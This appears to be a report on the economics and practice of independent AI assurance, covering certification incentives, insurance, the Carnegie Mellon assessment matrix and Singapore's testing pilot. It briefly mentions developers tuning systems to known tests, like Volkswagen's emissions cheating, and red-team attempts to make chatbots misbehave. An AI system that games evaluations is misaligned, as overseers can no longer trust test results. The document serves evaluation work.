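An example shows how much depends on the strictness of the check. Suppose developers have already built 100 systems, 50 of them safe. Buyers pay 100 for a system they know is safe and 20 for one without a pass, which they assume is unsafe whether it failed the check or its developer declined it. If every developer applies, and all the safe systems and 10% of the unsafe ones pass, then 50 of the 55 systems that pass are safe. A system with a pass is therefore worth (50 × 100 + 5 × 20) ÷ 55, or about 92.7. The developer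 of an unsafe system has a one-in-ten chance of earning an extra 72.7 by applying, so it will apply only if the check costs less than about 7.3.

If the check is lax and half of the unsafe systems pass, the same calculation gives very different results:

| | Strict check | Lax check |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems that pass | 10% | 50% |
| Passing systems that are safe | 91% | 67% |
| What buyers will pay for a passing system | 92.7 | 73.3 |
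| Most that an unsafe developer would pay for the check | 7.3 | 26.7 |

Suppose the check costs 10, including staff time and delay. Under the strict check, unsafe developers don't apply, so every system that passes is safe and buyers will pay the full 100. That raises an unsafe developer's expected gain to 8, which is still less than the cost of the check. Under the lax check, every unsafe developer applies and half of them pass. Safe developers then receive 73.3, or 63.3 after the cost of the check. If building a safe system costs 70, they will leave the market, as they did when there was no check.

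Something like this seems to have happened with website privacy seals. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that bodies certifying AI agents could be incompetent or captured by the industry they check, and cites the seal company TRUSTe, now TrustArc, as an example. In research published in 2011, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one.

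A developer can also weaken a strict check by trying several laboratories. If an unsafe system has a 10% chance of passing at each laboratory, and the developer can try three and hide the failures, the system has a 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, chance of passing at least once. A pass would then be worth about 83 instead of 92.7. This assumes that the laboratories make independent mistakes. If they all run the same test, a second attempt helps less, but the developer can look for a laboratory with an easier test. Laboratories also have a reason to be lenient, because the developer usually pays them.

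Buyers would struggle to spot a lenient provider today. The UK government found in its 2025 roadmap that the quality of assurance services was unclear, and that none of the existing certifications for AI assurance skills came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

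### Developers who decline and buyers who don't ask

The calculation assumed that buyers treat the lack of a pass as a bad sign, but many buyers don't check whether a product has one. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of the assurance industry, cites a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools need certification before they reach the market. People who believe this have no reason to ask for a certificate.

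Suppose only one buyer in ten asks whether a developer has passed, and the rest pay the average price of 60 regardless. With the strict check, a safe developer's expected gain from passing falls from 80 to 8, so it will no longer pay the 10 that the check costs. A risky developer loses almost nothing by skipping it. Even a perfectly strict voluntary scheme could therefore attract no developers.

When buyers do notice that a developer has declined assurance, they can't be sure why. A small firm may not be able to afford the fee. Others worry about exposing trade secrets or, according to the British roadmap, about compromising their systems' security by sharing too much. Buyers will therefore either penalize these firms along with the reckless ones or excuse them all.

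### Finding faults early

A developer may save money by finding and fixing its own mistakes early, whether or not buyers ask for assurance. Suppose that repairing the triage tool would cost £300,000 before launch and £1.2 million afterwards, when the developer would have to replace it in every hospital. An early review costs £60,000. Since early repair would save £900,000, the review is worth buying if it has more than a one-in-fifteen chance of finding a fault. But if hospitals and patients bear £800,000 of the later cost, early repair saves the developer only £100,000, and the review must have more than a 60% chance of finding a fault. These invented figures show how a check can be worthwhile for everyone together and still be a poor purchase for the developer.

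Testing early can save money on repairs, but that alone is not a reason to hire an outsider, because the developer's own engineers know the system best and can start sooner. An outsider adds most where those engineers are likely to share a blind spot, or where managers have stopped listening to them.

Early checks can also slow a release. Assurance providers told the DRCF that this leads some firms to put commercial delivery ahead of reviewing their systems. And some faults appear only after launch, such as the fall in accuracy when a hospital changes how nurses record symptoms. A developer that pays for a thorough review before launch and nothing afterwards would miss them. Most customers seem to buy assurance this way. Pratt reports in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, based on conversations with assurers, that monitoring after deployment is the service customers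 request least.

### Waiting for the law

Law tends to arrive late, and sometimes it doesn't arrive at all. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) records that the European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on civil liability for harm from AI in October 2025. In Britain, DSIT wrote in November 2024 that the government intended to place binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful systems, but the AI Security Institute still can't compel any of them to hand over a model.

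*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that the market may have moved on to the next generation of systems by the time a statute is in place, and that voluntary certification can give buyers and regulators something to use in the meantime. It presents certification as one of three layers. Regulation sets a legal minimum, standards turn that minimum into technical specifications, and certifiers check systems against the standards.

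This scheme is a problem for anyone who wants certification to come first, because if the standards follow from the law, a late law delays the standards and leaves certifiers with little to check against. The missing standards that delayed the EU's rules would have held up a voluntary certifier too. ISO/IEC 42001, a general standard for how organisations manage AI, already exists, but an auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some of its criteria by doing either "the littlest amount" or an enormous amount. Until the law arrives, it is probably better for assessors to test specific claims, such as the triage tool's 95%, which they can do without a statute as long as the parties agree on what each claim means.

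A more political worry is that companies will use voluntary schemes to delay legislation. They can point to a scheme as proof that the industry has the problem under control, and busy lawmakers may believe them even if the riskiest developers never joined. Supporters of certification deny that this is their aim, and *Closing the AI Trust Gap* rejects certification as a replacement for regulation, but companies may still use it as one. The effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe the laws that would otherwise have passed.

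Voluntary schemes might also speed up legislation by training assessors and showing lawmakers which checks are practical. One auditor whom Groves and colleagues interviewed around the start of 2025 proposed mandatory annual audits from 2027, leaving about two years to build up the industry. The auditor thought developers keep their work in order when they know someone will check it every year. Under this plan, developers would act before audits became mandatory, but they would do so because a law was coming.

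### Seatbelts and diesel engines

Groves and colleagues take one case for voluntary safety work and one against it from the car industry. A Volvo engineer designed the three-point seatbelt in 1959. The company crash-tested it systematically, used the results to show that it protected people, and waived its patent rights so that competitors could copy it. As other manufacturers took up the design, governments followed. British law required manufacturers to fit seatbelts from 1965, but rules on wearing them came only in 1983 and 1991. Volvo also built a lasting reputation for safety.

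This fits the argument well, because a company moved first, gathered evidence, benefited commercially and gave lawmakers a proven solution. But Volvo did the testing itself, so the case is better evidence for rigorous internal testing than for hiring outsiders. It also differs from AI because a customer can see whether a car has a seatbelt, and the seatbelt mostly protects the buyer and their passengers. Even so, it took legislation to make seatbelt use widespread, and Britain first required people to wear one 24 years after Volvo's design.

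Volkswagen spent years marketing its diesel cars as low in emissions. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the company had fitted many of them with software that made them emit less in tests than on the road. Groves and colleagues conclude from the scandal that companies can use internal standards to whitewash unethical practices, and that assurance needs enforcement.

The case also shows that companies can evade compulsory checks, since Volkswagen cheated on official tests. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road, where the software didn't detect test conditions. An AI developer that knows a test's contents could similarly tune a system to do well on it.

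The two cases also differ in who gets hurt. Exhaust fumes harm everyone nearby, so a driver has little selfish reason to pay for a cleaner exhaust. Many harms from AI also fall on people other than the buyer. When an employer buys recruitment software, for example, the applicants it wrongly rejects are harmed. The employer might even prefer a cheaper system that treats some applicants unfairly, as long as nobody finds out. Frontier Economics lists "positive externalities", or benefits to people outside the transaction, among four reasons why the British market for assurance is smaller than it could be. The others are unequal information, uncertainty about the AI market and failures of coordination.

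The gap is widest for catastrophic risks. One evaluator told Groves and colleagues that their national security concerns cover what developers do with models internally as well as the products they sell. If a model is never sold, its developer has no customers to signal to.

### Who asks for assurance

DSIT's 2024 study found that both supply and demand in Britain were below their potential. It estimated that customers might spend an extra £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion, a range too wide to be much help in judging the unmet demand. Only 44% of the business leaders it surveyed felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing regulation. Many of the rest should be potential customers, but limited understanding of assurance was one of the biggest obstacles. Those who bought assurance mostly wanted to protect their reputations.

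Consumers put little pressure on companies to provide assurance. People in DSIT's focus groups worried about a limited range of harms, and judged technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and quality marks, though they wanted more information about high-risk uses. DSIT concluded that consumers' buying decisions don't give companies a clear signal about which risks matter.

Providers told the DRCF that many firms may not realise how important outside validation is, and most thought regulators could help by creating demand for it. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* also traces demand to regulation, liability or market expectations. The non-profit, which brings together companies and civil society groups, co-hosted a workshop at a standards summit in Glasgow in March 2026. According to Pratt, 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in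 the field. When the organisers asked 76 people which remedies were most promising, 46% chose legislation, 41% chose greater transparency through registers of AI uses and incident reports, and fewer chose insurance.

Groves and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 15 interviews with auditors, model evaluators and people who work on standards or training. The interviewees overwhelmingly named regulation and market forces as most likely to turn assurance into a profession. Two thought companies had too little incentive to adopt assurance without regulation and liability, and two saw the most work in industries that already have strict rules, such as banking and healthcare. But most doubted they could count on new regulation, given how many governments were moving away from it.

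Some interviewees had seen the market work as the argument predicts. A multinational consulting firm asked one of its suppliers to go through certification. The supplier found the process very intensive, but it could then work with many of the consulting firm's competitors as well. One interviewee also claimed that audited AI performs better. Evidence of this would be a strong argument for assurance, but any difference might arise because companies that commission audits are better run.

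Nearly everyone in these studies sells, studies or promotes assurance, so their enthusiasm for legislation should carry somewhat less weight. Their reports of weak demand are more credible, because few businesses like to admit that they lack customers. Groves and colleagues concluded that customer demand may be too diffuse or weak to build the profession, although they expected it to be a key driver while regulation remained patchy.

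Investors could also apply pressure. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that audits and certificates help investors and buyers check a company's claims, and that a public failure can damage the company's reputation. That only works if the results are public, and voluntary assessors don't publish them consistently. techUK reported in June 2026 that investors now require evidence of assurance before investing, that insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and that procurement teams have begun to write AI governance into contracts. However, techUK isn't neutral, because it leads the industry group in the consortium that is building the assurance profession. The insurance market's record is also less encouraging than techUK's account.

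### What insurers have done

In theory, insurance is an attractive way to encourage safer AI development. techUK's *Understanding AI insurance and the role it plays in AI assurance* describes how insurers can examine a system's uses, possible harms and safeguards, then set a premium that reflects the risk. Safer developers would pay less, and an outside assessor could help the insurer identify them.

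In 2025 and 2026, many insurers chose to exclude AI instead. In 2025, W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and the managers of benefit plans. It removes cover for almost any claim that involves using or developing AI. In January 2026, according to the law firm Fenwick, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies cover businesses against claims for injuries and property damage. In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use three such clauses, though nobody yet knew how many would adopt them. According to Lucas's *Why your clients probably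 aren't covered for AI* (2026), the exclusions were spreading through both general liability and professional policies by November, and most clients hadn't checked their cover.

A blanket exclusion weakens the argument because it treats a carefully assessed system the same as an untested one. The developer can't earn a lower premium if the insurer won't cover the risk at all. An exclusion could still help indirectly, since a company that has to pay for its own losses has more reason to avoid them, but only if the company knows about the exclusion.

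Although some insurers are retreating, *Does AI need its own insurance market?* (Snape, 2026) found that dedicated AI policies were gaining ground. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). In one survey, 63% of executives wanted to buy insurance against AI risks, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. A Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries also found high demand (Carrier Management, 2025). The association warned insurers about adverse selection, because the companies with the riskiest AI may be the keenest to buy.

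Insurers that want to sell this cover need to know which systems are risky. A representative of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re said, "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." Without that information, insurers would charge everyone extra for the uncertainty, including developers who deserve a discount. Outside assurance could supply the information, but insurers have been slow to insist on independent checks before. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that cyber insurers began to verify applicants' claims independently only after the wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021. Those insurers could scan a customer's internet-facing systems from outside, but such a scan can't show what an AI agent has authority to do or what happens when it makes a bad decision. Customers also resist giving insurers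 internal data that might count against them in a claim dispute.

Partnership on AI concluded that insurance is "not a ready-made lever" for assurance, because insurers need many of the same things that assurance providers lack. It also expects insurance to mainly cover legal liability, which would leave out harms that nobody can sue over.

The clearest recent change in what insurers look at came from a new law. Snape (2026) reports in *California's new AI restrictions raise fresh questions for EPLI* that limits on automated employment decisions have made insurers pay more attention to customers' contracts with AI vendors and to human oversight of the systems. EPLI is insurance against claims by employees and job applicants. This scrutiny falls well short of requiring an outside assessment, and there is little evidence that insurers commonly require one or offer a discount for it.

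### What public buyers have done

Governments could create demand for assurance without passing a law by buying only AI that an independent party has checked. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* predicts that demand for certification will be highest in government and in regulated fields such as health. Hospital trusts and tax authorities are also large customers, and they act for the people their systems affect, so they have more reason than most buyers to care about harm to others.

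So far, governments have mostly made plans. In 2024 DSIT said it was looking to build AI Management Essentials into government procurement in the medium term. This is a free questionnaire about how an organisation manages AI, and the supplier would fill it in, so it is a first-party check. In February 2026, Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* was still recommending that governments review their procurement rules to support assurance. Public buyers that have made an outside assessment a condition of purchase are hard to find. In British defence and security, where the state is the main customer, Imperial College London researchers attribute weak demand to tight funding, slow procurement and confusion about what providers offer.

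Public bodies have sometimes commissioned checks themselves, as British police forces did for live facial recognition. Buyers can also write contracts that allow for a check later. Some providers told the DRCF that they struggle to examine systems their clients bought from another company, so they have a right of access written into the purchase contract before the client signs it.

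## How an assurance provider works through an AI system's lifecycle

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a procedure for outside assessors to evaluate an AI system from the first idea through to its monitoring in everyday use. They published the interview questions, the scoring sheet and a template for the final report so that other assurance providers can use or adapt them.

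### The Carnegie Mellon procedure

The assessor starts by finding a named person for each of six roles. Leaders set the organisation's goals and policies. Designers turn those goals into a technical problem and plan how people will use the result. Developers prepare the data and train the model. Deployers pilot the system and fit it into existing work. In this scheme, deployers are people on the project, not the organisation that buys the tool. For the hospital's triage tool, the end-users would be emergency nurses, and the affected community would be patients and anyone who speaks for them. One person can fill several roles, and here the people filling them would come from the tool's developer and the hospital.

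The interviews cover eight stages: deciding whether AI is worth using, turning the need into a technical problem, collecting data, processing it, modelling, testing, deploying and monitoring. There isn't time to ask everyone about every stage, so the assessor draws up a responsibility matrix, a grid with the roles down the side and the stages along the top. Each cell records how much responsibility that role had at that stage, and the assessor asks more questions where the responsibility was greater. Kim and colleagues leave the grid blank because projects differ, although they expect developers to carry much of the responsibility for modelling in almost every project.

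Some questions go to nearly everyone, such as what they would change about how the team handled a stage. Others depend on the role. Leaders have to explain which alternatives to AI they considered and what would make them shut the system down. Developers describe how they dealt with missing values, and deployers describe how they would know when to go back to an earlier version. Nurses would explain how they use the ranking in their decisions. Patients may know little about how the model works, so they would get only a few general questions about how it might affect them and how they can comment on it.

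People forget things or leave them out, so the assessor also collects the data, source code, models and documents from each stage. The code should include whatever the team used to analyse its test results. If the triage developer had tried six versions and advertised the best one, an assessor would be most likely to find out here.

The assessor then scores the system on a maturity matrix. The report template lists 41 rows, and each row gets one score for process (how the team worked) and one for outcome (what the work produced), which makes 82 scores. Process scores come from the interviews, and outcome scores come from the data, code and documents. Each runs from 1 to 4. The row on "organisational feasibility", which covers how well the system fits the way people already work, looks like this in paraphrase:

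| Score | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1, lagging | The team hasn't considered how people do the job now or where the AI would fit | The current way of working beats the AI in every relevant respect |
| 2, basic | The team knows how people do the job now, but has only part of the picture or lacks agreement on how the AI will fit | The AI follows some good practice, but it forces major changes and fits badly even after them |
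| 3, intermediate | The team has agreement on how the AI will fit or what has to change, but could still learn more from staff or documents | The AI follows most good practice and fits overall, despite major changes |
| 4, industry-leading | The team has that agreement and no obvious gaps in its understanding | The AI follows good practice and fits the way the organisation works |

The only difference between process scores of 3 and 4 is whether the team still has something to learn. Two careful assessors could easily disagree about a team that had consulted the day-shift nurses but not the night shift.

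### From 82 scores to one grade

The assessor gives each stage, and the system as a whole, one of four grades. Grade 1 means the assessor didn't have enough access to judge. Grade 2 means the system falls short of the baseline the industry expects. Grade 3 means it meets the baseline but lacks evidence of best practice, and grade 4 means it meets best practice.

For this purpose, Kim and colleagues combine the eight stages into five groups. If a lack of access prevents the assessor from scoring any row in a group, the group gets grade 1. Otherwise its lowest score decides the grade: a lowest score of 1 gives grade 2, a lowest score of 2 gives grade 3, and a lowest score of 3 or 4 gives grade 4. The overall grade is the grade of the worst group. The triage tool might come out like this:

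| Stages | Lowest score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on AI and defining the problem | 3 | 4 |
| Collecting and processing data | 2 | 3 |
| Modelling | 3 | 4 |
| Testing | 2 | 3 |
| Deployment and monitoring | 1 | 2 |
| Whole system | | 2 |

Here the score of 1 is for monitoring, because nobody has set up a way to check the tool once the hospital starts using it. If the developer and the hospital introduced monitoring but didn't decide who would update the model, that score would rise to 2. The overall grade would then rise to 3, provided no other score in the group was a 1.

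The overall grade depends on the worst result, so a developer can't hide a serious gap behind good scores elsewhere. But all the rows count equally, so a team that failed to document its modelling gets the same overall grade as a team that has no way to switch off a harmful model. The description of grade 4 refers to "state-of-the-art industry standards", but a system can earn that grade by scoring 3 in every row, with no industry-leading scores.

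The rule on access also gives a developer that expects a grade 2 an incentive to withhold a document and receive a grade 1 instead. This would help the developer only if customers thought "inadequate access" sounded better than "lack of compliance", as some probably would.

The report gives the grades, lists the people the assessor interviewed and the material they examined, and states that the assessor is independent. For each row of the matrix graded 1 or 2, the assessor recommends what the organisation must do to reach the next level. On the next visit, the assessor checks whether the organisation has done it. If it hasn't, the assessor finds out what prevented it and may recommend something else.

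Kim and colleagues would ideally have the assessor repeat the whole assessment after every stage. They think that if money is short, the assessor may do the most good at the start, when the organisation is deciding whether to use AI, because mistakes are cheaper to fix then and the people who know the reasons for each decision are still there.

### What happened when the researchers tried it

Two members of the team tested the procedure on two systems, in interviews that lasted one to two hours each. The first was the private firm's retired document-tagging tool. They interviewed four people who between them had led, designed, developed and deployed the tool, but none of the staff it was meant for. The leader they interviewed said the project had started because the business was keen "to show that they're doing something in the AI domain". Management had pushed ahead with little evidence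 that the tool was technically feasible. The leader had joined later to sort out problems with the modelling, and so had missed the early decisions. The firm had no central team to set documentation standards.

For the housing assistance system, which was still in testing, the researchers interviewed seven people: three who had designed, developed and deployed it, one leader and three end-users. One end-user wanted to know how the model affected people downstream but had no way of finding out. This person also struggled to remember the early stages, wasn't sure their answers had helped, and thought people in need of housing might not understand the questions "at all". The researchers didn't interview anyone in need of housing. Three different teams had worked on the model over time, and some knowledge was lost when people left.

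These problems are real but common, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and the staff already knew about them. A good interviewer might have found them without a matrix. The tagging tool wasn't an independent test of the matrix either, because the team had used those interviews to help write it. Applying the matrix to the tool exposed gaps in the interview questions, which the team filled before starting on the housing system.

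The trials examined only process, so the outcome half of the procedure remains untested, and Kim and colleagues don't report an overall grade for either system. Under their rules, the missing data and documents would probably have meant grade 1 for both.

They also interviewed six experts: three with jobs or past jobs in financial services, two lawyers in the car industry and a director at a non-profit. None of them used the procedure. They watched a presentation of about ten minutes and then gave their opinions, and most thought it was complete and easy to learn. Their doubts are more informative:

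- One found the procedure too high-level, and another thought it suited general-purpose AI less well.
- Three pointed out that many companies buy a model from someone else, so the assessor would have to skip or replace some of the stages.
- The same three expected mistakes because assessors differ in skill and judgement, and one of them thought the consequences could be "quite severe" for a risky system.
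- Both lawyers wanted the assessor to keep working with the organisation and help it improve, although accountants would count much of that as advice.

Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory because they studied only whether people could use the procedure and whether it found meaningful problems. They had no comparison group and didn't check later whether either organisation had improved. They think a proper test would be a randomised study over several years, comparing the procedure with other approaches or existing practice. They also assume, without testing it, that better processes lead to better systems. PwC, which sells assurance, sponsors the Carnegie Mellon centre that funded the research. The procedure may still be a good one, but nobody has yet shown that using it makes an AI system safer.

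### Techniques for collecting the evidence

The Carnegie Mellon matrix has to fit any AI system, so it can't tell an assessor how to measure whether a triage tool treats older patients fairly. The UK government's introductory guidance has the opposite gap. It describes techniques for collecting evidence but gives no rule for turning the results into an overall conclusion. The guidance illustrates most of them with short scenarios, which suggest where each belongs in the lifecycle:

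| Stage | Technique | What the assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the system is for | Risk assessment | Identifies what could go wrong, including damage to the organisation's reputation |
| Planning | Impact assessment | Anticipates wider effects, for example on equality, human rights and the environment |
| Data, then testing | Bias audit | Looks for unfair differences between groups in the data or the results |
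| Testing | Performance testing | Measures the system against a clear benchmark |
| Testing, and after updates | Formal verification | Uses mathematics to prove that the system meets a stated requirement |
| Before sale | Conformity assessment | Checks the product against a standard or legal requirement |
| Before entering a new market, or in use | Compliance audit | Reviews whether the organisation follows the law and its own policies |

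The techniques near the top of the table depend mostly on judgement, because there isn't yet a system to measure. In the guidance's example of a risk assessment, an online education company wants AI to choose videos for its users. Staff raise concerns in workshops, then fill in detailed questionnaires, and the company's internal auditors rank the risks. In the example of an impact assessment, a waste company that is still planning an AI sorting system adapts a public questionnaire, then publishes its answers and what it will do about any harm.

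A bias audit needs a working system or at least a dataset. In the guidance's example, a company has built its own AI to sift job applications, and a third-party auditor finds that it favours candidates from a certain area. This matters because an address can be a proxy for ethnicity or age. A common measure of such a gap is the impact ratio, which is one group's pass rate divided by the highest pass rate of any group. If the tool passes 30% of applicants from one area and 20% from another, the impact ratio for the second area is 0.67. To judge whether the gap is unfair, the assessor also needs to know why it exists and what gap the criteria allow.

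Formal verification can prove that a system meets a requirement for every possible input, which testing can't do. In the guidance's scenario, a bank hires a consultancy to verify an updated model for mortgage applications before using it. Suppose the triage developer claims that, with everything else unchanged, a lower blood oxygen reading never makes a patient less urgent. Running the tool on a thousand old cases could show that the claim is false, but only a mathematical proof could show that it is true for every possible patient. A proof covers only the requirement that someone wrote down, so the tool could satisfy the oxygen rule and still miss patients with sepsis.

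The guidance recommends combining several techniques and using more of them when the risks are higher. For the triage tool, performance testing could check the advertised 95%, a bias audit could check whether that figure holds for older patients, and an impact assessment could examine what happens to patients the tool ranks low.

### Singapore's pairing of companies with testers

In 2025, Singapore ran a larger trial that focused on technical tests, which the Carnegie Mellon trials lacked. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot that February. The pilot brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations with generative AI applications. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore, and the rest in eight other places, including the UK, the US and Germany.

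According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), every application had to use a large language model or a similar model that also handles images or sound, and had to be live or on its way to going live. The tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or used the application, and had to test the whole application instead of just the model inside it. Checks on whether a company had followed the right procedures were out of scope. Some of the companies found their own testers and the foundation matched the others. Nine of the pairings give an idea of the range:

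| Owner of the application | Tester | Application | What the tester looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changi General Hospital | Softserve | Summaries of medical reports, with recommended follow-up | Wrong facts or recommendations |
| Changi Airport | PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI | Chatbot for travellers | Unsafe content, invented answers and needless refusals |
| Synapxe | AIDX | Health information assistant | Failure to block requests outside its policy |
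| Checkmate | Advai | Checker for scams and false claims | Ways for an attacker to fool it |
| MIND Interview | Fairly | Screening of job candidates | Impact ratios by sex and race |
| Standard Chartered | PwC | Draft emails to wealthy clients | Invented or contradictory statements |
| NCS | Parasoft | Assistant that rewrites computer code | Insecure or poor-quality code |
| Tookitaki | Resaro | Anti-money-laundering assistant | Wrong amounts, dates and names |
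| Fourtitude | AIDX | Customer service chatbot in Malaysia | Content offensive to religious or ethnic groups |

The other eight owners included the drug company MSD, the bank UOB and three organisations that stayed anonymous. Twelve of the 17 applications were for an organisation's own staff, and in 12 cases a person was involved before the output had any effect.

Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, affecting 13 of the 17 cases. Ready-made benchmarks can check whether a chatbot produces toxic content, but not whether it answers correctly from a company's own documents. Testers therefore wrote their own questions, adapted old records or used AI to generate new cases. For the airport chatbot, Guardrails AI invented a set of typical users and generated large numbers of unusual but innocent requests from them. PRISM Eval made thousands of attempts to get the same chatbot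 to misbehave.

At Changi General Hospital, Softserve compared the application's final output with a medical expert's. To locate errors as well as count them, it also checked whether the model had taken the right facts from the reports, and whether those facts led to the right recommendation under the medical guideline. If the facts are right and the recommendation is wrong, the fault must be in the later step. These checks required access to the application's intermediate steps, because an assessor can't tell from the final output alone which step failed.

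The pilot also showed that a test result can depend on how a measure is defined. Many testers score a summary for "faithfulness" to its source, which can mean either that the source supports every statement or merely that it contradicts none of them. If a summary describes a patient as a smoker and the medical report doesn't mention smoking, the summary passes only under the second definition. A general score for completeness may also treat all facts alike, even though getting the number of polyps wrong may make an otherwise good colonoscopy summary useless.

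Testers had another language model mark the answers in 13 or 14 of the 17 cases (the foundation's text and table give different figures), because people take too long to read thousands of them. They used human reviewers about as often, partly to check the AI's marking. PwC's Leigh Bates warned that a model might mark an application too highly if it was built on the same model or a closely related one, although PwC hadn't seen this in its own work. It can also be hard to find out why the marking model gave a particular mark.

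Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total on testing over two to four weeks, much of it deciding what to test, and most testers ran only a few hundred test cases. Running 300 random tests gives a 95% chance of catching at least one failure if an application fails once in every 100 requests, but only a 3% chance if it fails once in 10,000.

Catching a one-in-10,000 failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 random prompts. In a guest article for the AI Verify Foundation, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI estimated that about 10,000 would be enough, but that many gives only about a 63% chance. Testers can improve the odds by using simulated users and deliberate attacks to focus on the requests most likely to go wrong, but then the failure rate in the test no longer matches the rate in ordinary use.

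IMDA and the foundation chose not to see the test results, perhaps because companies would otherwise have hesitated to join. Their report is a good source on how testers work, but it therefore doesn't give pass rates or show whether the applications improved. Like Kim and colleagues, they had no comparison group.

### What Singapore did next

AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants asked for more training, common standards, accreditation of testers and more automation. They wanted one of the standards to ensure that two testers who examine the same system reach the same result. IMDA had meanwhile drafted a "starter kit" of voluntary testing guidelines, which at first covered four risks: invented answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack.

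In July 2025, the pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. According to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), each round of testing lasts up to three months and ends with a published case study or report. Taking part doesn't give a company regulatory approval.

By May 2026, the programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The latest group contained 13, so the total apparently includes the 17 from the original pilot. That is modest growth for a year in which the use of AI spread quickly. Changi General Hospital returned, this time with Guardrails AI, to test a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis and drug doses. AIDX tested a chatbot that offers early emotional support to children, and Resaro tested a legal research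 tool for the Singapore Academy of Law.

That same month, the foundation announced a scheme to accredit testing firms. According to the AI Verify Foundation, it has since launched the scheme and named the first accredited firms, which had to show technical competence, readiness to operate, sound finances and good standing. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the scheme among three measures that IMDA presented on 14 October 2026.

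Another of those measures was a second starter kit, this one for AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks with little supervision. Only three of the 17 applications in the 2025 pilot had used a language model in this way. The kit follows reports of agents acting in unintended ways, and it covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes, according to Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*. Its four steps include identifying the risks and designing the tests, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*.

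### Keeping findings up to date

A test lasting a few weeks can't account for what happens to a system afterwards. *AI assurance emerges as the operational backbone of AI governance* (Galvez, 2026) reports that speakers at a summit in Singapore in May 2026, including the foundation's executive director and the head of Resaro, called for accredited third parties to evaluate AI agents continuously while they are in use. Resaro would gain business from this, but last year's report could indeed become misleading if the developer retrains the model, the form for recording symptoms changes, or nurses gradually stop questioning the ranking, and the developer controls only the retraining.

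*Frontier AI Auditing* makes the most detailed proposal for dealing with this. It concerns the leading AI companies, but much of it would work for a triage tool too. Every finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, its safety settings and how people access it. The assessor would also state in advance which changes would require another review. After such a change, the finding would automatically lose its status or drop to a lower one until the assessor had reviewed it. A simpler alternative is to give each finding an expiry date.

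For the triage tool, a finding might read: "Version 3.2 catches at least 95% of urgent adult patients at this hospital, as long as nurses record symptoms on the current form." The finding would lapse as soon as the hospital introduced a new form, even if the model hadn't changed. By contrast, the EU certificates described earlier can last four or five years.

How often the assessor returns would depend on how fast things change:

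| What changes | How the assessor keeps up | Example for the triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly: management, safety culture, security | A thorough review once or twice a year | Who has the authority to switch the tool off? |
| In steps: training, new releases, incidents | A review whenever one happens | Does the retrained model still catch urgent patients? |
| Constantly: the system's behaviour, its settings, how people use it | Automated monitoring that sends alerts | Has the share of patients marked urgent suddenly fallen? |

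Other industries already do something similar. Organisations with an information security certificate must maintain their safeguards and correct weaknesses as conditions change, and an aviation company that no longer meets the terms of its approval must apply to have them changed. However, AI developers may update their systems far more often than an airline changes its operations, and an update's effects can be subtle or slow to appear.

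Automated monitoring is the hardest part to get right, because staff who get too many false alarms tend to start ignoring alerts. Suppose the triage tool normally marks 20% of patients as urgent and the hospital sees 1,000 emergency patients a week. Chance alone will move the weekly share by a percentage point or so, and an alert set at three standard deviations would go off if the share fell below about 16.2% or rose above 23.8%. With a stable mix of patients, that alert would produce a false alarm roughly every seven years. If the hospital monitored 50 separate measures this way, it would get about seven false alarms a year, and more in a bad flu season.

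The share marked urgent is also only a rough guide to safety. The tool could keep marking exactly 20% of patients as urgent while picking more of the wrong ones. To detect this, someone has to follow up the patients it ranked low, which takes time and usually a doctor's judgement. Monitoring can therefore show when an assessor should return, but it can't replace the tests they would then run.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also expects developers to tell the assessor before they make important changes, and cautions assessors against overreacting to small ones. But there is no agreement yet on how much a system has to change before it needs a new assessment. Financial auditors have established ways to decide whether an error in the accounts is large enough to matter, but nobody has worked out the equivalent for a model that has learned from another year of patient records, or for one that is slightly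 better overall but slightly worse for patients over 80.

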